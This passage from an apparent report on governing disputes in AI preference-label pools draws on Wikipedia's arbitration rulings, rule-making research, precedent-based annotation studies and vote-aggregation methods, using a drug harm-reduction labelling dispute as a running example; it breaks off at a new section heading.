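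A pool's staff could give the panel the labels, reasons and messages under neutral codes, without saying who wrote them or how many labels each person has contributed. This would be hard to do on Wikipedia, where the record of a dispute is full of names. The staff could also accept statements only from people with evidence to add. If the panel still treated veteran contributors more gently, their conduct or the evidence would be a more likely explanation than their reputation. No one has tested this procedure on a preference pool, and members of a small community might recognise each other anyway.

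### Conduct rulings in the Palestine–Israel dispute

A panel can rule on conduct even when people disagree over values and neither side will change its mind, as ArbCom did with Wikipedia's articles about Israel and the Palestinians. In January 2025, it banned eight editors from the topic indefinitely for misconduct, without judging which side was right. Two of them were pro-Israel, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025). The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* lists examples of the misconduct, including repeatedly overriding other people's revisions, closing a debate unilaterally to lock in a change, insulting people and misrepresenting sources.

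*Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025) reports that the committee voted 8–6 against a site ban for one of the pro-Israel editors but imposed a suspended one. If someone complained about the editor in the following 12 months, the arbitrators could impose the ban quickly.

They also created a new penalty for people who edit little outside the Arab–Israeli topic area. In any 30-day period, no more than a third of such an editor's edits to articles, drafts and their talk pages can be in that area. An editor who wants to make ten edits there has to make at least 20 elsewhere. This limits one person's influence on the topic while still letting them contribute to it, and it gives them a reason to do other work. A pool could apply a similar limit to a contributor who supplies a large share of the labels on drugs, without deciding whether that person's views on drugs are wrong.

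The dispute continued. In April 2025, after reviewing a 244-page dossier about a chat group, the committee banned two more editors from the site for misconduct elsewhere online. Some editors called the decision slow and "toothless", according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025). Administrators have also enforced the committee's rulings against others. They banned one editor, who had made more than 54,000 edits, from the topic, as Bandler reported in *Wikipedia bans anti-Israel editor from editing articles on Israeli-Palestinian conflict*.

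In June 2026, Wikipedia indefinitely banned Larry Sanger, its other co-founder. Editors said he had recruited supporters off the site for an initiative against bias. Sanger denied it and called the process a "kangaroo court", according to *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting 'anti-bias initiative'* (Bandler, 2026). He said the initiative was meant to protect disfavored views, including pro-Israel ones. An official reason that cites only conduct may not convince people who believe they are really being punished for their opinions.

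In October 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, objected in *Damage Done* that banned editors' work stays on Wikipedia unreviewed. The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS* reports the ADL's figure that 91% of one permanently banned editor's changes were still in place. The ADL is a party to the wider argument, and the figure doesn't show that the surviving changes are biased, because a prolific editor also fixes dates and spelling. But the gap it describes does follow from the rule against judging content, which lets a committee remove an editor without deciding what to do with the editor's text.

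These cases don't show whether the articles improved. ArbCom could stop particular people from fighting in a particular area, and it penalized editors on both sides. It couldn't make editors agree about the conflict and didn't try to.

### Jerusalem, where the community had to decide

ArbCom can still make sure that somebody settles the content. Its policy lets it propose ways for the community to resolve a content dispute. In December 2012, it went further and ordered editors to hold a binding RfC on the introduction to the article on Jerusalem. They had fought for years about whether to call the city the capital of Israel.

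Wikipedia editors debated the wording of the Jerusalem article's introduction in 2013. Outside closers read the discussion and announced the outcome, which was to stand for three years. The new introduction said that Israelis and Palestinians both claim the city as their capital and that neither claim has wide international recognition. The arbitrators had required a decision and set its timing, but had no say in the wording.

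This is Wikipedia's closest equivalent to a binding ruling on a question that divides people by their values, and some of its features are worth copying. The people who ordered the discussion didn't judge it. The losing side knew when it could try again, and until then nobody had to keep defending the text against the same objections.

A pool's panel could order a discussion of the drug item in the same way, appoint three closers and set how long the outcome would last. That would stop contributors from reopening the item every week, but it might not produce a primary label. The closers of the Jerusalem discussion had sources and a neutrality policy to apply, and the text they adopted could report both claims. Three closers reading the drug item's comments under the pool's two unranked rules could easily find no consensus again, so the discussion would need a fallback set in advance.

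### Conduct rulings in a preference pool

Most of the misconduct ArbCom punishes has a close equivalent in a pool. The shares below come from Hoffman and Mehra and add up to more than 100% because one case can involve several kinds of misconduct. The last column is an inference.

| Misconduct on Wikipedia | Share of cases | Equivalent in a pool |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-social behavior | 65% | Insulting or harassing other contributors |
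| Edit wars and other refusals to seek consensus | 47% | Switching a primary label back and forth without discussing it |
| Breaking editing policies | 42% | Citing a source that doesn't support the stated reason |
| Impersonation | 28% | Labelling one item from several accounts |
| Contempt for earlier rulings | 10% | Returning under a new name after a ban |
| Disorder across a whole article | 7% | A topic on which every discussion turns into a quarrel |

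A panel can judge these cases from logs and messages, without needing a view on drugs. The procedure can therefore transfer almost unchanged, including the separate votes on facts and penalties. Panel members should also step aside if personally involved in the dispute, as arbitrators are expected to under ArbCom's policy.

Panels should not adopt one of Wikipedia's offences, persistently pushing a point of view. Wikipedia can punish an editor for this because its policy requires neutral articles. But a contributor who prefers the refusal on every drug question may be doing what the pool asked, which was to say which answer they think is better. If a panel could call that "biased labelling", the majority could use conduct rulings to remove the minority. The exception is a pool that has told contributors to apply its specification and set their own views aside. Ignoring the specification is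 then a breach of the task, though the panel should still check that the contributor hasn't just read an ambiguous rule differently.

The pool also has to decide what to do with the labels a banned contributor leaves behind, the problem the ADL raised about articles. Suppose one person cast three of the 11 votes for B from separate accounts. Removing the two extra votes turns 11–9 into 9–9. Now suppose the same person voted only once and was banned for insulting someone. Their label is still a sincere opinion, and deleting it would change the record of what contributors think for a reason unrelated to the drug item. A sensible rule would be to remove labels that are products of the misconduct and keep the others with a note, so that users of the dataset can leave them out if they prefer. If the person had faked references, the pool could ask anyone who had relied on them to label the item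 again.

Contributors could also abolish the panel, or it could run out of willing members. English Wikipedia's committee has lasted more than 20 years, but Spanish Wikipedia's ended. The study of the Spanish committee covers only 89 cases. A pool should store its panel's rulings with the data they affect, so that they still make sense if the panel disappears.

### Choosing a panel for questions of value

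ArbCom's record offers no precedent for a panel that answers questions about values, such as whether an assistant should give an adult advice on taking an illegal drug more safely. Anyone who wants such a panel for a pool has to design it from other evidence.

The panel would need to rule on general questions, because it could never keep up with single items. Hoffman and Mehra counted 373 completed ArbCom cases by the end of 2008, and Grisel counted 524 by July 2020, which is about 13 new cases a year. At that rate, the roughly 600 safety disputes in the MultiPref dataset would take 46 years. A panel could work faster than ArbCom, because a label is a much smaller matter than an arbitration case, but it would do better to decide which of the two rules comes first when an adult has already chosen to take a drug. That ruling would cover the drug item and others like it.

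An *elected* panel lets contributors remove members whose decisions they dislike. ArbCom shows that volunteers will stand for election and do the work for years. But elections favor people who are already well known, and Grisel's interviews suggest that elected arbitrators feel pressure from large groups. That pressure distorts judgments about facts in conduct disputes, and a group that won the election could treat its victory as permission to write its own views into the labels when the panel rules on values. If most of a pool's contributors are young men, as OpenAssistant's annotators were, the elected panel will probably reflect them rather than the people who use the assistant.

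*Experts* can give useful evidence on the drug item. A toxicologist can say whether B's advice is accurate, and a drugs worker may know whether people who get a refusal go on to take the drug anyway. That knowledge doesn't entitle them to decide how to weigh a user's safety against the law, and they may disagree about it, as the experts who rated AI answers on mental health did. The safety experts for the DICES dataset also called replies unsafe more readily than ordinary raters did, so a pool that let such a panel make the final decision would probably produce a more cautious assistant than most of the public would choose.

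A randomly chosen panel comes closest to meeting Coyne's conditions for annotators who act as an authority, as long as the developer treats its decision as binding. Random selection also makes it harder for a faction to win seats by organising, though members can still be pressured once people know who they are. Who is in the population being sampled matters as much as how the panel is selected. A random draw from a pool's volunteers represents only those volunteers, and a draw from the public needs money and recruitment that most open projects lack.

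Small random panels are also erratic. Suppose that 55% of a large population would prefer B after hearing the arguments. A random panel of 11 would produce a majority for B only 63% of the time. Two such panels, working separately, would reach opposite results 46% of the time, so it would be hard to persuade the losing side that the matter was settled. A panel of 101 would favor B about 84% of the time. A larger panel costs more and leaves each member less time to speak, so a pool could afford one for only a few questions a year.

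These strengths suggest giving each kind of panel a different job. Contributors could elect a small panel to rule on conduct and complaints about procedure. Experts could answer written questions about accuracy and likely harm, and publish their answers with sources. A large random panel could read those answers, hear the best arguments from each side and vote on the question of values. The developer would have to promise beforehand to follow the result, because otherwise the vote would only be evidence of what informed people think. Nobody has tried this combination on a preference pool.

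For the drug item, the random panel would receive the two conflicting rules, the toxicology reference and the reasons from the closed discussion. If the panel put adults' safety first, the pool could adopt B as the primary label and keep the 20 individual labels beside it. The ruling should have an end date, like the Jerusalem ruling, so that supporters of A could ask for a new panel later without proving that anything had changed.

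## Turning decisions into written rules and precedents

Suppose the random panel puts adults' safety first and the pool adopts B. The next contributor may have to label a question about fasting, or one from a user who plans to take the same drug and drive home. The pool has to tell that contributor how the ruling applies to these questions. It can write a general rule or file the drug item as a precedent, a past decision that people apply to similar cases. Wikipedia's editors mostly write rules, and researchers have studied those rules long enough to see how they change over time.

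### From essay to policy

An editor who keeps making the same argument on different talk pages can write it up as an essay and link to it in the next dispute. If the idea catches on, someone can propose it as a guideline or policy, and it then needs consensus like any other change. Heaberlin and DeDeo (2015), in *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, found 1,976 pages about norms on English Wikipedia. These are the main kinds:

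| Kind of page | Standing | Pages in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | Advice or opinion, sometimes a minority's | 1,255 |
| Proposal | A possible rule, still under discussion or rejected | 182 |
| Guideline | Generally accepted, with occasional exceptions | 113 |
| Policy | Widely accepted, and all editors should normally follow it | 56 |

There are about seven essays for every guideline or policy, so most of the arguments that editors write down never become rules.

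A rule page usually starts from a general need, unlike the principles that ArbCom publishes with its rulings, which start from a single case. Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, gives the example of a 2008 guideline that requires better sources for medical claims. Its writers worried that badly sourced articles could hurt readers. Anyone can edit a rule page later, but the change needs consensus to last.

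### Rules that grow and then set

*Don't look now, but we've created a bureaucracy* (Butler, Joyce and Pike, 2008) compares the word counts of the first and then-current versions of Wikipedia's policies. *Wikipedia and Rules Proliferation* (Goldman, 2009) calls the result a dramatic example of how sets of rules expand, and compares it to the growth of the US Copyright Act. Slate (2014) pointed out that even the rule "Ignore all rules" has several essays explaining when an editor may invoke it. Length is a crude measure, though, because a rule also gets longer when someone adds a helpful example.

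*The Evolution and Consequences of Peer Producing Wikipedia's Rules* (Keegan and Fiesler, 2017) examines 725,000 revisions to 2,012 pages of English Wikipedia's rules and rule discussions. Over time, editors revised the rules less and debated them more. Older rules were longer and got more of the attention. The rules were still changing after more than a decade, but they had become harder to change.

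Wikipedia's most important rule pages appeared very early. Heaberlin and DeDeo scored each page by how often a reader who mostly clicked links at random would land on it. The top 20 pages in 2015 all existed by the end of 2006. Eleven of them dated from before 2004, when Wikipedia had less than 3% of the active editors it had at its 2007 peak. Pages' scores in 2001 also correlated strongly (0.87) with their scores in 2015.

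Age alone didn't make a page important, since many early pages became obscure. The first editors may have written good rules, or people who disliked the rules may never have joined. Heaberlin and DeDeo also suggest that editors find it easier to reinterpret a famous rule than to replace it. They imagine that if the first editors were students who could answer criticism at any hour, those students might write rules that assume quick replies, which would put later editors with less flexible jobs at a disadvantage in disputes.

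Another of their findings applies to the drug item. As Wikipedia grew, its pages clustered around separate central norms, and editors rarely wrote pages connecting two norms. One exception is "Civil POV pushing", an essay about people who break the neutrality rule while staying polite. A pool therefore can't count on its contributors to rank the safety rule against the rule on lawbreaking unless someone asks them to.

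To check whether English Wikipedia was unusual, Hwang and Shaw (2022), in *Rules and Rule-Making in the Five Largest Wikipedias*, repeated parts of Keegan and Fiesler's analysis on 780 rule pages in English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish. In all five editions, editors wrote most of the rules early, and revisions later became rarer and smaller. Activity shifted to discussion on the talk pages in every edition except Spanish, where about 60% of revisions were still to the rules themselves.

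The language editions' rules also diverged. Of the 780 pages, 259 had no counterpart in any of the other four languages. Another 221 had counterparts in all four, but these represent only about 44 shared rules, each with five versions. The shared rules were older and had far more revisions. Some pages may appear to lack a counterpart only because editors have not yet linked them to equivalent pages.

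At least 16 of the 29 rules from Japanese Wikipedia's first year started as translations from English. A pool that copied OpenAI's Model Spec would also start with borrowed rules, but its contributors could read them differently from the people who wrote them. In *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a Korean Wikipedia editor says that calling an athlete "one of the world's best" breaks the neutrality rule as Koreans read it, even with a source. English Wikipedia accepts such descriptions under the same rule.

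If pools develop as these encyclopedias did, a small group of early contributors will write most of the rules that everyone else works under. Keeping the first set of rules short, and having each rule expire on a set date unless contributors renew it, could limit the early group's influence over later contributors.

### When the losing side leaves

A community can also change what a rule means without editing it. Steinsson argues that this happened to Wikipedia's neutrality policy, in four steps:

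1. **The rule was ambiguous.** Early editors took neutrality to mean describing both sides of a dispute. The article on homeopathy reported what its advocates said and what its critics said.
2. **Two camps formed.** One wanted articles to rely on strong sources and state scientific findings as facts. The other wanted a wider range of sources, with every contested claim attributed to someone.
3. **The first camp won early.** ArbCom's rulings on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006 mainly penalised prolific editors from the other camp, officially for their conduct. New guidelines on reliable sources and fringe theories also helped the winners.
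4. **The losers left.** Some gave up and others were banned. The winners now had greater numbers and more experience, and newcomers learned their reading of the rule as the correct one.

By 2020, the introduction to Wikipedia's homeopathy article called the practice pseudoscientific. To see how widespread this change was, Steinsson rated the introductions of 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism for each year up to 2020. The five-point scale ran from treating a fringe view as normal to debunking it outright. The articles moved towards debunking, and none moved the other way.

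Steinsson then traced the people involved through talk pages, noticeboards and rulings. To check across the whole site, Steinsson sampled community votes that depended on how to treat fringe views and looked up what the voters did afterwards. Those who voted for the more lenient reading left Wikipedia at a higher rate.

Other causes could have produced the same pattern. Better sources may have appeared, and stricter sourcing rules could have changed the articles even if every editor had stayed. People who join to promote one cause may also leave sooner than others, whatever ArbCom decides. Steinsson considers and rejects several rival explanations. He also points to Croatian Wikipedia, which had the same core rules but lent credence to pseudohistory, so the text of the rules alone can't have guaranteed the English outcome.

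Steinsson identified some members of the losing camp from proceedings in which they already faced penalties, and people in such proceedings are more likely to be banned whatever their views. The votes are better evidence because they record people's opinions before they left. They still can't show that losing made anyone leave, so the sequence is plausible, but how much of the change it explains is uncertain.

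The editors who won Wikipedia's disputes at least had the scientific literature on their side. In a dispute over values, when people leave the pool, its labels become a worse record of what people think. If contributors who favor refusals stop contributing after losing on the drug item, the next vote on drugs will look like growing agreement. The pool's organizers could check for this by counting how many people from each side are still labelling a few months after each ruling.

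### The Dutch sourcing rule

Disagreement over labels can also expose a fault in the rule itself. Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream*, from their work helping Dutch Wikipedia editors build an AI model to rate article quality.

The Dutch editors had definitions for their best articles and their worst. They had been discussing the grades in between since 2004 without agreeing on any, and they were reluctant to adopt English Wikipedia's. Starting in 2020, the developers and a small group of editors worked out a scale and a model together:

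1. They drafted a crude scale from A (best) to E. Grade C, for example, meant an article between 3,000 and 5,000 bytes long. The developers trained a first model on it.
2. Editors reviewed the model's ratings of 100 articles, 20 from each grade. One commented that an article seemed to meet the criteria for C but deserved a D, partly because it relied on a single report. The editors rewrote the scale, and everything above E now needed at least one source.
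3. The developers chose 100 articles that an improved model had rated B, C or D. Three different editors labelled each article, and they disagreed on 56.
4. An experienced Dutch editor who acted as a go-between asked the labelers why. Several had applied the source requirement very strictly. Some older articles named their sources only in a comment attached to an edit, so articles that seemed good could get low grades.
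5. One editor defended the requirement as a good reflection of quality, but others wanted to relax it. The group agreed to demand a source only from C upwards, and to accept a general reference under a heading such as "literature" or "external link".
6. The editors went back over the articles and agreed on labels under the new scale. A model trained on 160 examples then reached 80.8% accuracy across the five grades.

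A majority vote would have labeled every article on which two of the three editors agreed, but it would have left the faulty requirement in place. The accuracy figure shows that a model could learn the revised scale, but the editors had settled the new labels in discussion, so we don't know whether three people working separately would now disagree less. The account also comes from people who ran the project and had not planned it as research.

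The editors listed ratings that looked wrong on a page for "strange ducks" and reviewed the new entries every week. Each entry required changing the model, changing both the guideline and the model, or correcting someone's understanding of the guideline. A pool could collect odd scores from its reward model in the same way. On the drug item, though, it might find that half of the people involved still thought the rule was wrong, even though the model had learned it and everyone had understood it.

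### Deciding by precedent

People who can't agree on a principle may still agree about a particular case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports this as the main attraction of guiding AI systems by cases. Its author has since begun working with researchers developing the method.

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, sets out the idea using requests for legal advice as the example. The researchers gathered 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts considered five types of response, ranging from a content warning to a specific answer with facts, and explained what their choice depended on. For a question about a mobile game company's legal strategy, it mattered whether minors played the game and whether advertisers also collected data. GPT-4 then wrote variants of the questions with such details changed. In the last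 stage, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each response is. For the drug item, experts in such workshops would probably pick out the user's age, whether they have already decided, and whether anyone else could get hurt.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested precedents against written rules. They recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities to decide whether to keep or remove comments. Another 60 people, in two groups defined by their experience of toxic content, rated how toxic social media posts were. Participants working from rules read the guidelines, ticked those that applied and made a decision. Those working from precedents followed a different procedure:

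1. Software found the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new one.
2. The participant marked which of them were true precedents and which differed in some important way.
3. The decisions in the chosen precedents determined the answer.

The answers based on precedents matched the group's known decisions more often in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. Language models following a similar procedure gained 20.8 to 32.9 points in the same four. In the fifth, the community AmItheAsshole, neither people nor models improved significantly. Chen and Zhang suspect that its moderators' tolerance for ambiguous posts left less for precedents to clarify.

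In those four groups, when participants read the past cases and then decided freely, they did no better than with rules. AmItheAsshole was again the exception, with free decisions beating the rules by 20 points.

The comparison favored precedents because the past cases and the correct answers came from the same records. It shows that precedents can help people continue a community's practice, including any bad habits. A pool's first ruling on drugs has no earlier practice to follow, and an 11–9 vote would be a weak reason to make that ruling binding.

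### Writing rules with cases attached

*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines rules and cases in one tool. Users vote on concrete cases, explain their votes and attach the cases to proposed rules. This lets a group see whether its members disagree about a rule's wording or about what should happen in a case. In a three-day test in two university classes, 68 students wrote rules on using generative AI in their coursework. A random half of each class used a version without the case features.

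Kuo and colleagues measured how divided the final votes were by their entropy. If p is the share of votes in favor, then

H = −(p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p))

A unanimous vote gives 0 and an even split gives 1. The drug item's 11–9 vote would score 0.99.

| | Class 1, with cases | Class 1, without | Class 2, with cases | Class 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules proposed | 19 | 31 | 11 | 19 |
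| Rules with majority support | 14 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Share with majority support | 74% | 23% | 73% | 37% |
| Average entropy of the votes | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The percentages make the second class's result look more impressive than it was. Its two groups ended up with eight and seven well-supported rules, so the main difference was that the group with cases wrote fewer proposals that failed. Only the full version included AI assistants that helped with drafting, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the cases. Instructors and outside raters found the rules written with cases clearer and more nuanced, but also less concise and possibly too comprehensive to use as they stood.

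### Rewording a rule until readers agree

A pool could instead try to write rules that everyone reads alike. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how far existing rules are from that. The study adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its models and had five open models judge whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the models split on more than half of the conversations. They split on over 85% for the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

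He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. One was to tell every judge how to read a rule. They wrote 12 instructions, such as keeping narrowly to the text or following the rule's broader purpose, and tested them on the five most disputed rules with 5,000 conversations. For each rule, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction. The instructions that helped varied by rule.

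The other remedy was to reword the rules. One model proposed new versions of a rule, and a second model judged conversations under each version 12 times, with a different reading instruction each time. The method favored versions that led to the same judgment across the 12 readings. For the rule "minimize overall threats to humanity", average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033 once the wording included the instruction to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity".

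Some of this agreement may come from rules that require less. One original rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version only forbids promoting or condoning them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A reader could fail a cake recipe under the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but would have to pass it under the new one. (The paper's discussion describes this change in the opposite direction, but the two duties differ either way.) Most of the seven people who compared the selected versions saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments may still differ from what the rule's writers intended.

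They also explain that lawmakers sometimes prefer vague wording because people who disagree can all vote for it, each expecting their own reading to prevail. A pool might quickly agree that "responses about drugs should be responsible", but the two sides would resume their argument on the next drug question.

### A rule and a precedent for the drug item

The panel's decision could become this rule:

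> If an adult has decided to take an illegal drug, prefer a response that accurately explains how to lower the danger over one that refuses.

As a precedent, the same decision might read:

> A 25-year-old says they will take a party drug and asks how to lower the risk. The panel preferred answer B, which gives accurate harm-reduction advice, to answer A, which declines and refers the user to a helpline. It relied on the facts that the user is an adult, has already decided to take the drug, and is risking only their own health.

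Suppose a 30-year-old says they will take the same drug and then drive home, and asks how to make the drive less dangerous. One response gives tips for the drive and the other refuses. The rule favors the tips, because the user is an adult who has decided to take an illegal drug and the tips might lower the danger. But the precedent doesn't apply, because a drugged driver can kill someone else. The contributors would have to discuss the new case, and many who supported B would probably choose the refusal.

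A precedent can also apply to a case the rule doesn't cover. An adult who has decided to fast for ten days might ask how to do it more safely. The rule covers only illegal drugs, but all three facts from the precedent are present, so a contributor could cite the precedent in favor of giving advice. Someone who prefers refusals could reply that the panel was thinking about drugs and never considered fasting. The precedent doesn't settle which similarities count, but the two would at least be arguing about specific facts.

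The contributors could repair the rule by adding "unless the plan endangers other people". Later exceptions might cover pregnancy and then prescription medicines, and the pool's rules would grow as Wikipedia's did. PolicyCraft would allow contributors to keep the rule short and file the driving case under it, which might avoid some of these additions. However, they would then have to search a growing number of cases, and two people might find different ones.

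### Newcomers and old labels

Long rules are hardest on newcomers. Wikipedia is notoriously complicated for new editors, and Steinsson argues that this gives experienced editors a decisive advantage in disputes. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) cites research showing that wikis become more bureaucratic and more closed to newcomers as they grow. A pool can spare newcomers some of this difficulty by asking for their preference before showing them any rules, since the rules only matter once a discussion begins. It could also link each rule to the discussion that produced it. He et al. note that courts use such records to interpret laws, while the AI constitutions they studied have no comparable records.

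Changing a rule also leaves labels in the pool that are based on the old wording. If the exception for danger to others takes effect in June, a drugged-driving item from May may still have a primary label favoring tips. A reward model trained on items from both months would learn from two conflicting rules.

Contributors don't have to label everything again. When the Dutch editors revised their scale, they collected new labels only for the middle grades, because the definitions of the best and worst articles hadn't changed. PolicyCraft asks anyone who edits a rule to check whether the labels on its attached cases still fit. A pool could do something similar, provided that each primary label records the rule it relied on and that rule's version:

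1. List the items whose primary label relied on the old version.
2. Apply the new wording to each one, and leave the label alone if the answer is the same.
3. Reopen the items that come out differently. Mark the old label as superseded, with the date, and keep it in the record.
4. Withdraw any precedent that depended on a superseded label, or contributors will go on applying the old rule through it.

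Suppose 60 of the roughly 600 safety disputes in MultiPref had relied on the old wording. With a record of rule versions, volunteers would have to check only those 60 instead of all 600.

Individual labels need separate treatment. If the pool asked contributors to apply its specification, a label from May is based on an outdated version, and the pool should ask again. If it asked for their own preference, the label should stay as it is.

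## Choosing a counting rule and what to record

The 20 contributors to the drug item voted 11–9 for B, the harm-reduction advice, but the closer found no consensus. Counting votes alone would have produced a label as soon as the last person answered. A slower method needs a reason for the wait, and the people running the pool also have to decide how much of the disagreement to store.

### The case for majority labels

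Counting labels takes almost no time, whereas Wikipedia's formally closed RfCs took 46 days on average. Contributors know beforehand how the item will be decided, and anyone can check the result by adding up the labels. There is also no closer for a determined group to lobby. Majority rule gives every contributor the same weight and doesn't favor either response at the start.

Where a question has a right answer, mathematics supports counting too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the argument to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. His theorem covers majority votes between two options. Suppose each of n contributors, an odd number, has the same chance p of being right, and none of them influences the others. The chance that the majority is right is

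P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. For eleven contributors who are each right 60% of the time, adding up the chances of exactly six, seven and so on up to eleven correct answers gives about 75%. With 101 such contributors, the majority is right 98% of the time.

The 75% averages landslides with narrow results, so a 6–5 vote still carries only a 60% chance of being right.

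### Where the theorem stops helping

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. Whether B's advice is accurate has an objectively correct answer, but whether an assistant should help someone take an illegal drug may not. Even a contributor who thinks the drug question has a correct answer can't use the theorem without showing that people get it right more often than not, and nobody can grade their answers without first assuming which one is correct. If each contributor were right 40% of the time, a majority of eleven would be right 25% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2%.

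A majority vote can still settle a question of values if the contributors have the authority to decide it, but the margin is then not evidence of who is correct.

Contributors who share a bias also violate the assumption of independence. Suppose each person has a 70% chance of being right on three-quarters of factual questions, but a common misconception lowers that chance to 30% on the rest. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall.

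| Contributors | Majority right, no shared bias | Majority right, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

However many people join, the majority still gets the misleading quarter wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem than Condorcet's for voters who are not independent: large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. They say their theorem restores the importance of deliberation and education, which seem unnecessary in Condorcet's version. In the example, the majority can get more than 75% right only if the misconception is corrected.

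A majority label also leaves out the size of the majority. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) examined Arabic comments that three annotators had checked for sexism. Of the comments the researchers coded, 19 made derogatory generalisations about women but had a majority label of "not sexist". For 14 of those 19, one of the three annotators had chosen "sexist", but the final labels don't show this.

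### Weighting contributors by reliability

Some contributors are more careful than others, and a pool might want to give them more weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to do this when nobody knows the right answers. Their example was patient records, where different observers may record the same patient differently. In a common version of the method, a program does the following:

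1. It takes the majority label on each item as a provisional answer.
2. For each contributor, it counts how often they chose A or B when the provisional answer was A, and again when it was B. These counts give the contributor's error rates.
3. It recalculates the probability of each answer on every item. The probability that the answer is A is proportional to the prior chance of A, multiplied by the chance that each contributor would have given their actual label if A were right.
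4. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene's method works well when a true label exists. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it in a simulation with twelve annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With three labels per item, the method recovered 88.2% of the true labels, compared with 81.2% for majority vote. Without the two bad annotators, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. So the method helps a pool most when some contributors are careless or malicious.

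On questions of value, however, the method can count a minority view as error. Suppose the same 20 contributors have already labelled 100 items. Sixty were factual, and each contributor got 54 of those right. The other 40 were about values, and the 11 who now prefer B took one side every time while the other nine took the opposite side. The majority label on those 40 items therefore always matches the view of the 11, so the program estimates that they are right 94% of the time and the other nine 54%.

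For simplicity, this calculation uses this one accuracy figure for each person instead of separate error rates for A and B. The weight of a vote is then ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), which is 2.75 for the larger camp and 0.16 for the smaller. On the drug item, B gets 11 × 2.75 = 30.3 and A gets 9 × 0.16 = 1.4. The difference corresponds to odds of about three trillion to one that B is the true answer. The weighting turns an 11–9 vote into a near certainty and treats the nine dissenters as barely more accurate than a coin toss, although they were exactly as accurate as the others on every factual question.

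Ivey and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation. They divided 150 artificial annotators into groups of 80% and 20%, and varied how often the groups held different views. Dawid and Skene's method, majority vote and three related methods all recovered the larger group's view, but they recovered the smaller group's view less often as the groups disagreed more. The researchers warn that someone using such a method could mistake good annotators who disagree for poor ones.

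A pool could still use reliability weights for factual questions, such as whether B understates the danger of mixing two substances. It should estimate the weights from factual items alone, so that nobody's answers on toxicology count for less because they hold an unpopular view on drugs.

### Requiring a larger majority

A supermajority rule adopts a label only if a set share of contributors above half, such as two-thirds, supports it. OpenAssistant's settings included a threshold of 0.6 for accepting a prompt or reply, with three reviews each, so two approvals were presumably enough.

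On factual questions, requiring two-thirds agreement produces fewer but more accurate labels than a simple majority. If eleven contributors voted independently and each was right 60% of the time, at least eight would agree on about 33% of questions, and they would be right on 91% of those. A simple majority would label every question and be right on 75%.

When the dispute is over values, a higher threshold mainly guards against mistaking a chance majority for a real one. If a large community is split exactly in half, a random sample of 20 members will still produce a majority for one side 82% of the time, but a two-thirds majority (at least 14 votes) only 12% of the time.

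The drug item falls three votes short of 14, so it would have no primary label. A 13–7 vote would fail as well. The pool's default for unresolved items would then apply, which gives the minority a veto if it prefers that default. The threshold can also block a view that most of the community holds. If 75% of the community favored B, 20 randomly chosen members would give it at least 14 votes only 79% of the time.

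### Ranking more than two responses

Ranked pairs, the method OpenAssistant used to merge rankings, accepts the strongest head-to-head majorities first and skips any that contradict them. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), a response that beats each of the others head-to-head always wins, and adding near-copies of a response doesn't help its rivals. The second property is useful because language models tend to produce similar answers. If a ballot contained three nearly identical refusals and contributors could name only one favorite, the refusals would split their supporters' votes.

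With only A and B on the ballot, B wins 11–9. Now add the compromise response C, which discourages use but lists the most serious dangers. Suppose the contributors rank the three responses like this:

| Ranking, best first | Contributors |
|---|---|
| B, C, A | 7 |
| C, B, A | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 |
| C, A, B | 3 |

C beats A 14–6 and B 13–7, while B still beats A 11–9. These results are consistent, so the final order is C, B, A. The compromise wins even though only seven people ranked it first. But it could win only because someone wrote it, so whoever decides which responses go on the ballot has a good deal of influence over the winner.

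OpenAssistant could gain little from the method. Its settings changed during the project, but those Kilcher and colleagues published allowed at most two replies to a message and required three rankings. Even with three replies, three rankings can be too few. If the majorities run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), each must be 2–1, so none is weaker than the others and there is no basis for choosing which to skip.

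### Agreement across opposed groups

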